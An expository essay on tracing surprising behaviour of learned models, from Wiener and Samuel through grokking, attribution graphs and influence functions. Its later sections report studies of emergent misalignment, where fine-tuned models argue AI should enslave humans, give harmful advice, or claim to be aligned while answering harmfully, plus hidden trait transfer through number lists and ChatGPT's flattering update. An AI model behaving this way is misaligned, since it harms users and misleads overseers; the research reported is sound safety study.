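A network's surprising success at predicting a psychiatric diagnosis from medical records might not confound anyone for long. Doctors who vaguely suspect a psychiatric problem may order different tests or schedule more appointments, and the network could predict the diagnosis from those. The surprise would then concern doctors' habits and not the disease. Like Morgan's experimenters, users of a learned model should first suspect their own set-up and try again. But the existing records are already complete, so they have to collect new ones from patients.

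Morgan could say that the confounding comes from the hospital's observations and that the network only revealed it. This seems right, and it preserves her view that new facts about the world come from the world. But a learned model has features of both models and experiments, which she separates. Its output follows entirely from what went into it, as in a model, but the theory may still be unable to explain that output, as in an experiment.

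### What Wiener and Samuel disagreed about

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote an early program that learned to play checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used such programs to argue against the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. He held that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

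Wiener described a game-playing program that learns. Its programmer gives it a list of factors, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they can move, and it chooses moves by a weighted sum of these. From time to time it stops playing and searches the record of past games for the weights that best separate wins from losses. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine could clearly outplay its programmer. The list of factors was fixed, but he thought the weights and the tactics showed originality.

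Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their language suggests. Samuel claimed that a machine's behaviour is determined by what is put into it, and his "subsidiary intentions" allow for weights that nobody planned. Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he worried that this could take longer than the machine needs to act, or even generations. In his example, the owner of an automatic bottle factory may go bankrupt from unsold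 stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Morgan's claim includes no time limit, so it is compatible with everything Wiener feared. Samuel was not persuaded, and in later comments on Wiener's work he still referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel's account of derived intentions works well for his own program. He wanted it to win, he wrote the factors, and he could see from the weights how they served that purpose. For a language model, the programmers' stated objective is to predict text, and the text comes from people who were trying to persuade, comfort, sell and deceive. If the trained model produces a sales pitch, that output derives from the programmers' rules in Samuel's sense, and so does any behaviour they were trying to prevent. His claim is still true, but only because "derived" now covers everything that training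 can produce.

### A test that a machine passes by baffling its designer

Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors turned Lovelace's remark about machines that originate nothing into a test. In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that Turing's own test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a typed conversation, had encouraged programmers to build systems that merely trick people. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions of their alternative. A machine passes if:

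- it produces some output;
- it can repeat the process that led to the output, which rules out a hardware fluke;
- its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

A trained network meets the first two conditions, at least when its users fix the seed and the order of arithmetic. Whether it meets the last depends on what counts as an explanation. If a step-by-step trace is enough, every network fails, because the designer can print the parameters and list each multiplication. If the explanation must be one a person can grasp, the test is too easy to pass. A network that misclassifies one blurred photograph of a dog as a cat would pass whenever its designer couldn't say why. So would the Game of Life, since nobody can say why the R-pentomino takes so long to settle.

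Riedl reports the objection that no machine can pass the test, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output given enough time. On this view learning makes no difference, since the designer could deduce the data needed to produce the output. But many different sets of data might have produced it, so deducing one that would doesn't show which texts actually did. "Enough time" also has the same weakness as Morgan's "in principle".

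A machine can baffle its designer without being creative. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) warns that surprising results are not the same as creative ones, and Bringsjord agreed that this applies to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Riedl's version of the test doesn't depend on whether the designer can explain the output. A judge asks for a story or picture that meets a list of requirements, and the machine passes if it produces one.

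### What exactly is opaque

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware with particular data. Creel illustrates run transparency with a telescope on a high-altitude balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and corrupt the results in ways that reading the code would not reveal.

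A person can have determination and the complete trace without attribution or explanation. Someone with access to the parameters of a small network can follow an image through every neuron (the network's simple units) and predict how the network will classify it. She still won't know why the classification is correct or how much each neuron contributed. According to Creel, she understands the learning algorithm, which people wrote, but lacks functional transparency for the algorithm that training produced.

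Creel thinks that programs that evolve by mutation and selection also have this problem, as do climate models, where kludges obscure which algorithm the whole program carries out. In a climate model, the problem develops gradually as exceptions accumulate in an algorithm that people once understood, whereas nobody ever understood any version of a learned network.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, summarises the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between h-opacity, where people don't know *how* a model operates, and w-opacity, where they don't know *what* it represents. Simulations can be h-opaque, but Boge considers w-opacity new and characteristic of machine learning. The builder of a simulation decides what each variable stands for before writing any code, whereas the builder of a network decides only what the inputs and outputs stand for and leaves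 everything in between to training.

W-opacity can hide what a network has learned, as a study in particle physics shows. Pierre Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained networks to recognise simulated collisions that produced a particular kind of particle. The inputs were either raw measurements, such as the momentum of each track, or quantities physicists calculate from them, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Shallow networks needed the calculated quantities to do well. Deep networks did almost as well with the raw measurements, which suggests that they had learned some equivalent of the physicists' quantities. Baldi and colleagues could draw this conclusion because physicists had already invented those quantities. If the networks had learned a useful quantity that no physicist had thought of, the researchers would have seen only that the networks performed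 well.

Greif thinks part of the trouble is much older than machine learning. A computer can model almost anything with the same few basic operations, so no single operation resembles any part of the thing modelled. People have to establish what a computer model represents at a higher level, by interpreting its output. This is also true of a weather program, but its author included a variable called "temperature" to stand for temperature, whereas a network's parameters come without names.

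Others see mainly continuity between simulations and machine learning. According to a March 2026 essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Humphreys connected the two about thirty years ago, when neural networks were starting to attract attention. Physicists were already using Monte Carlo simulations that nobody could follow in practice, so he saw no reason why an inscrutable network should be useless. The essay adds that people are often opaque to one another, and even to themselves. It describes opacity as largely a practical matter of weighing the value of a result against the effort of checking how it came about. Alvarado also treats simulations and machine learning together.

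In *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, Grünke (2022) argues that opacity is no obstacle in principle to learning from simulations, but that not knowing what a model has learned could be a fundamental obstacle for machine learning. He illustrates this by comparing two chess programs. When he wrote the comparison in 2019, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that people had written, which gave explicit values to pieces and pawn structures, while AlphaZero used a neural network. Both programs searched more positions than anyone could follow, but a person puzzled by one of Stockfish's evaluations could look up which terms in the formula were responsible.

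The continuity view seems right about determination and about step-by-step traces, which are only longer for a trained network. But Boge and Grünke are right about explanation. The people who fixed CESM2 could suspect the clouds because the model had a part called the cloud scheme, written by colleagues who had given reasons for it. Someone investigating a trained network must first work out what its parts are.

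### Learning from a model without understanding it

Sullivan accepts that networks are opaque but argues that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject, is what stops scientists from learning about the world with them. Her example is Schelling's segregation model. Somebody can learn from it how mild preferences might divide a city without knowing which programming language it uses or in which order the agents moved. When Schelling published it, the model showed only that preferences could cause segregation. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that people have such preferences and move because of them, and limited evidence of this kind appeared only two decades later. This evidence reduced link uncertainty, although the model was no simpler than before.

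Sullivan's argument shows that ignorance of details can be harmless. But Schelling's readers know his main rule, that agents move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and they look for that rule in cities. With a network, the main rule itself is unknown. Sullivan recognises that a model whose algorithm is entirely unknown is a harder case than one with a few hidden details. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), which takes up her argument, asks how scientists can transfer understanding from a model to its target if they don't understand the model. For Deep Patient, linking the model to its target would mean connecting a pattern in the records to a feature of the illness, and nobody can look for evidence of that connection before identifying the pattern.

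Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, avoids this difficulty by giving the network a more limited role. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they defend them. Opacity matters when scientists present a network's output as a finding, but it does no harm if the output only suggests where to look and they justify the finding by other means.

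His main example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric quantities, such as lengths and volumes in the space around it, and with algebraic ones, including a whole number called the signature. They thought the two kinds might be connected, but nobody knew how. In 2021 a group of mathematicians and AI researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was very probably a connection.

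The group then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three inputs mattered far more than the rest, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope. They conjectured a formula relating it to the signature. The first version had counterexamples, but they corrected it and proved the result. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would hold even if the network had been right by accident.

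Researchers explained this surprising output well without finding out how the network produced it. They explained why the signature is predictable, which is a fact about knots. The explanation was therefore in terms of the subject, whereas Morgan claimed it would be in terms of the model. This is usually the better outcome for a scientist. But it depended on mathematicians being able to prove things about knots independently of the network, and a hospital using Deep Patient has no equivalent of a proof.

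### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The best-known surprise about language models concerned their size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Bedau used the word differently. They collected dozens of cases. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and the score rose sharply at about that size. They wrote that nobody could have predicted such jumps by extending the trend from smaller models.

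Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which traced many of the jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

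| Each token correct | All ten tokens correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model's score hardly moves as the model improves from 0.50 to 0.80, but it rises from 0.11 to 0.90 with the smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.99. A steady improvement in the model therefore looks like a sudden leap in its score.

Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with a rule that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model preferred the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

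This attribution was successful, and it was easy because nobody had to train a new model. By Galán and colleagues' definition, the sharpness of the jumps was an artefact of an accessory assumption. That assumption was in the researchers' way of measuring, not in the architecture, the data or any other layer of the model. If they had followed Morgan's phrase "traced back to the model", they would have looked in the wrong place.

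The result also explains less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. People also often want an exact match, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The table shows why a steady rise in *p* would make a model suddenly useful, but not why *p* rises, or why it reaches 0.99 for addition at one model size and not another.

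Later research found that scoring does not fully explain sudden improvements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that the random seed can also cause jumps. They trained many small networks on simple tasks such as counting, varying only the seed, then tested them on longer sequences than any in the training data. At some sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the networks got larger, the share of successful ones grew smoothly. But someone who trained only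 one network of each size could see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds. Researchers can train hundreds of networks this small, but a company normally trains its largest model only once, so it may be unable to tell whether a new ability came from the extra size or from a lucky seed.

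## How far surprising behaviour of neural networks has been traced

Researchers can analyse the parts of a network as small as Zhao and colleagues' to look for the calculation it performs. Neel Nanda and co-authors did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) for a network that suddenly improved at its task long after training seemed to have finished.

### Addition on a circle

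Nanda and co-authors trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to do addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the network soon got all its training examples right but still did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table of answers. Much later, its score on new sums rose abruptly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

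By studying the parameters, Nanda and co-authors found that the network was doing trigonometry:

1. It places each number on a circle. At speed *k*, meaning that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle *k* times, the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/113. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two positions using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which gives the position of *a* + *b*. A full turn doesn't change a position, so sums above 112 wrap around automatically.
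3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible.

A single speed barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 55 + 71 at speed 1, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. The network added up the scores from five speeds (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which gives 13 a total of 5 and 14 a total of about −2.

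Nobody had put trigonometry into the program or the examples. Like Pascal's triangle for Rule 90, the trigonometry explains why the network should get every sum right, including sums that were not in its training data. This is a full explanation, and researchers have none as complete for any other surprise in this section.

Nanda and co-authors also explained why the jump was sudden. They measured how well the network did when they kept only the five important speeds, and how well it did when they removed only those five. Both measures changed smoothly before the test score jumped. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists the three phases of training they identified this way: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The trigonometric method develops while the memorised answers are still interfering with it. During cleanup, a rule that penalises large parameters gradually removes the memorised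 answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the jump comes when the general method becomes strong enough to compete with the memorised answers. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, a gradual change inside the network made its score jump.

But this explanation applies only to the network they examined. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that a network trained on the same task may instead use an algorithm they called "Pizza", which averages the two positions. The midpoint between two points on a circle lies on a line through the centre, and all pairs of numbers with the same sum share that line. As with the two formulas for Rule 90, the examples don't determine which algorithm a network will learn.

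### Drawing a graph of one answer

Language models are much harder to analyse because they have billions of parameters and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a method for following how a model arrives at a particular answer. Researchers train a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that do much of its calculation. The component represents the model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by examining the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

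One of Anthropic's examples was a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this in the original model by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

The test identifies a step in the run that, if changed, would have changed the answer. This traces the answer to an intermediate result, not to a built-in assumption. The graph doesn't show why training produced a Texas feature or which texts it came from.

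Attribution graphs also leave out a lot. They describe a replacement model that only approximates the original, so researchers have to add corrections for the difference, and nobody knows what those corrections represent. The graphs also don't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each point, which may be what most needs explaining. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. When Anthropic (2025) released software for drawing graphs of other companies' models, it said that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

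Some newer methods are meant to make the network itself easier to understand, for example by training it with few connections so that there is less to disentangle. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that methods for understanding networks still have not advanced as fast as the networks' abilities.

### Finding the training examples responsible

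Researchers have to look at the training data to find out where a feature or an answer came from. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. This takes far too much computation for a large language model, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result.

The formula *wx* from the previous section shows how influence functions work. Its only example had input 2 and correct output 6, which *w* = 3 fits perfectly. Suppose the builder adds an example with input 1 and correct output 5. No value of *w* fits both, and the total squared error, (2*w* − 6)² + (*w* − 5)², is smallest at *w* = 3.4. An influence function estimates how *w* would change if she removed the new example, without repeating the training. At *w* = 3.4, the slope of that example's squared error is −3.2. The slope of the total squared error changes by 10 for each unit of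 *w*, a rate called its curvature. Dividing −3.2 by 10 gives an estimated change of −0.32, while the real change, from 3.4 back to 3, is −0.4.

For a model with many parameters, the same calculation is

change in *θ* ≈ *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*),

where *θ* stands for all the parameters, ∇*L*(*z*) for the slopes of the removed example's error and *H* for the table of curvatures. Multiplying the result by the slopes of any output gives the estimated change in that output.

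*H* has an entry for every pair of parameters, which makes 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers use approximations. The estimate also measures the effect of removing only one example at a time. If a thousand web pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the model would not reproduce the fact if all of them were removed. Shapley's rule would divide the credit among the pages, but it needs far too many training runs to be practical.

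Another approach is to search the training data for text that matches a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that finds the longest stretches of a language model's answer that appear word for word in its trillions of training tokens, and displays the documents that contain them. The system needs access to the training data, which most companies keep secret.

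A document that matches a model's answer may not have caused it. A model that writes "the capital of France is Paris" would almost certainly have done so even if any one page containing those words had been missing from its training data. The real source may also be worded differently from the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, and for snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

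The difference between training examples that match an output and those that cause it also affects how researchers judge tracing methods. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. But the benchmark it uses scores methods on finding texts that express the fact, whether or not those texts affected the model.

Retraining can settle the question when the dataset is small enough. In *Concept Influence* (2026), researchers ranked the examples in several datasets by their estimated influence on a model's bad behaviour, then retrained the model on filtered versions of the data to check the ranking. This method traces behaviour by altering runs, as in the search for the cause of CESM2's high sensitivity. It was practical because they repeated only the fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small dataset.

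### Insecure code and bad behaviour in general

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for Python code with an answer that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but unexpectedly it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguing that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

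Researchers used control datasets to narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the request presented as educational. Flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and it mattered whether the flaws looked like a betrayal of the person asking. These controls trace the surprising behaviour to a feature of the fine-tuning data, but they don't explain why that feature has such broad effects.

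Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked the car-maintenance model for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when training gave a model only a score for each answer, with higher scores for bad advice. Since a score contains very little information, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that training could easily strengthen.

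To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features, much like the features in Anthropic's graphs. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen markedly. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity while it writes. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

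Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during its original training, because its data include so many. Fine-tuning on insecure code then strengthens the imitation of a malicious speaker, since this makes insecure code more likely and so lowers the error on the fine-tuning examples. Such a speaker also says malicious things about other subjects, so the model does too.

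In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that fine-tuning on bad advice also weakened a feature associated with the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Restoring that feature reduced the misalignment score of every misaligned model to below 1%.

The toxic persona was also an early warning sign, since its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model's answers still showed no misalignment. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, and they could compare the model before and after a short fine-tuning. The search would be much harder for an investigator who didn't know what had gone wrong or had no earlier version of the model.

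### Personas, distances and formats

If a persona feature existed before fine-tuning, the original training must have produced it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the texts responsible. They fine-tuned four models whose parameters anyone can download on subtly harmful advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to test questions became misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice. Steering one of the models with a single feature raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%.

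They then searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many of these pages described villains, domination or abuse, while others were merely sarcastic. The models' training data was secret, so the researchers took the pages from a public collection that probably resembles that data. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that a page may activate a feature without having helped create it, which is a subtler form of the earlier problem with matching text.

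They tested the pages by fine-tuning models on them. Even when they turned the pages into answers to questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and almost a third of that model's answers were incoherent. They then used another language model to write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Fine-tuning on these raised the misalignment rate of Gemma 3, a Google model, to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random pages. The result therefore depended on both the content of the pages and the form in which it was presented. Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written data produced broad misalignment only in special cases, such as when the model became slightly incoherent.

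Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that harmful fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They measured how far the model's internal activity on each test question, before that fine-tuning, was from its average activity on the fine-tuning examples. The closer the question was to the examples, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the distances perfectly predicted the order of the answers' scores. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so single answers are probably harder to predict.

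When Li and colleagues instructed an original model to behave in an evil way, the average correlation fell almost to zero (−0.08). The instruction seemed to affect all subjects about equally, as an evil persona should, so they concluded that fine-tuning does something different. They also changed the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice. This cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

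Li and colleagues also found problems with steering. Earlier work had suggested that different harmful datasets push a model in much the same internal direction. The team took a model that was misaligned after training on bad medical advice and removed the direction associated with its misalignment. Its rate of misalignment fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. But when they instead removed the corresponding direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate rose to 15.3%.

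These results are evidence against a single persona that explains every case, but not against a family of personas. Wang and colleagues had found several relevant features, and different datasets activated different combinations of them. A persona might also be stronger on questions that resemble the fine-tuning data. Distance predicts which questions will get misaligned answers, but it doesn't explain why misalignment spreads beyond the training examples at all. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted the misalignment scores from the models' activity before fine-tuning, so this part of Li and colleagues' account has some independent support.

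OpenAI's misaligned reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". But written reasoning is not reliable evidence of what caused the behaviour, because it is another output of the same training. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

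Some of the surprise may also come from accessory assumptions in the experiments. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to lower a misaligned GPT-4o's score to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers saw a similarly quick recovery in their own models, but traced much of it to the length of the answers in their datasets. Once they made the lengths comparable, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. The speed of the earlier recovery in their models was an artefact in Galán and colleagues' sense. OpenAI's result may have had a different cause, but explaining it would require checking the answer lengths.

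*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that approximate influence functions can identify the training examples that cause the most misalignment, and that these examples differ from one model to another. An example's effect depends on the parameters the model already has, so an investigator can't find the most harmful examples just by reading the dataset.

Emergent misalignment is therefore well traced, in that researchers know which kinds of fine-tuning produce it, which features strengthen or weaken it in particular models and, to some extent, which examples matter most. But they don't yet agree on an explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that it is still an open question why narrow fine-tuning has such broad effects, partly because researchers have tested their explanations on different models and training set-ups, which makes the explanations hard to compare.

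### Traits that pass through numbers

In the case of insecure code, a reader could at least see that something was wrong with the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. A model called the teacher receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, the student, is fine-tuned on those lists, which never mention cats. The student may then answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

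In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed the teacher to love owls. After fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers, the student named owls as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%. When a teacher trained on insecure code wrote the numbers, some of the students' answers became malicious, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The transfer usually failed when the teacher and student were built from different base models, which suggests that the lists contained no hidden message that any reader could pick up.

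Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, both starting at 0. Its tendency to name owls is *u* + *v*, and its tendency to write a certain number is *u*. Training the teacher to name owls raises both parameters, say to 0.1, so its tendency to write the number also rises to 0.1. The student also starts with both parameters at 0. Training it only to imitate the teacher's use of the number raises its *u* to 0.1. Its tendency to name owls is then also 0.1, although its training data never mentioned owls.

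The general argument has the same form. Let *d* be the teacher's small change of parameters, and let *J* be the table of how much each output on the student's training inputs responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs on those inputs change by about *Jd*. Imitating them moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the two movements is

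*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student can't move away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was a step that lowered its error on some task, such as naming owls, then a small enough step by the student can't raise the student's error on that task, apart from negligible terms.

The argument requires both models to start from the same parameters, because otherwise they would have different tables. If the student's tendency to name owls were *v* − *u*, for example, imitating the number would make the student less likely to name owls.

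The theorem explains why a trait can transfer without related content, but not why owls rose to 60%. It covers only a small step in which the student imitates the teacher's exact probabilities, whereas actual students take many steps and are trained only on the numbers the teacher happened to write. It also doesn't predict how strongly the trait will come through, and an overlap of zero would satisfy it.

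Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later found that most of the transfer of traits came from a small number of tokens in the training data, at points where teachers with different traits would have written different things. When they left those tokens out of the student's training, most of the transfer disappeared. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes less computation because it trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, an important cause was something researchers had treated as a technical convenience. Outsiders can check this only in open models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes models for its customers.

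Subliminal learning is the hardest case so far for tracing behaviour by searching the training data. A search for "owl" would find nothing, and a person who read every list would see only numbers. Researchers could attribute the trait to the data because they had made the data themselves and could compare students trained on different teachers' outputs. A company that trains on text from many unknown models cannot readily make that comparison.

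### ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins

Companies have also published accounts of surprising behaviour in models used by millions of people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to a model's sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers because users sometimes prefer them. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

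Like A and B in the invented model, these changes may have had much of their effect only in combination. To find out how much each one contributed, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of them, and it reports no such experiment. It calls its account an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part", so the account lists plausible causes without establishing which ones mattered.

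OpenAI had more evidence in a later case. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Such words became still more common in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause.

One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was almost 80 times as common in a Nerdy answer as in any other. OpenAI then examined the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality by comparing answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score the answers containing either word higher.

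That left the goblins in ordinary answers unexplained. OpenAI found that during training, mentions of them had increased by almost the same proportion with or without instructions to be nerdy. It also found many creatures in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Some fine-tuning data come from the models' earlier outputs, so a habit rewarded in one round of training can appear in the examples for the next. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

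This is a good attribution because it identifies a particular reward, shows that the reward favoured the odd behaviour, and explains how the behaviour could have spread. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had trained the same model with and without that reward, but it doesn't report such a comparison. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the data for future training. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins. Nobody had decided that nerdy people talk about goblins, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured them.

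The builders supplied the reward, as Morgan's argument requires, but did not know about a preference they had built into it. It took them months to trace the surprising behaviour to the reward.

### Circuits that are hard to find, and too many of them

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, 2025) proves that there are limits to how far better tools and more time can extend these successes. A circuit here is a part of a network responsible for some behaviour. A researcher might want, for example, to find the smallest set of neurons that still gives the same output when she removes all the others. Even a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to check one by one. Unless P = NP, many such problems have no efficient method that always works, and often this is true even if an approximate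 answer is enough.

These results rule out a general method for finding the best circuit. Like the theorems about irreducibility, they concern every possible network, and a particular one may still be easy to analyse, as the network that learned modular addition was. Adolfi and co-authors also identified more modest questions that can be answered efficiently. For example, a researcher can quickly find a set of neurons that is enough to produce the behaviour and includes at least one neuron it can't do without, though the set may be much larger than necessary. Other researchers have looked for circuits with mathematical guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

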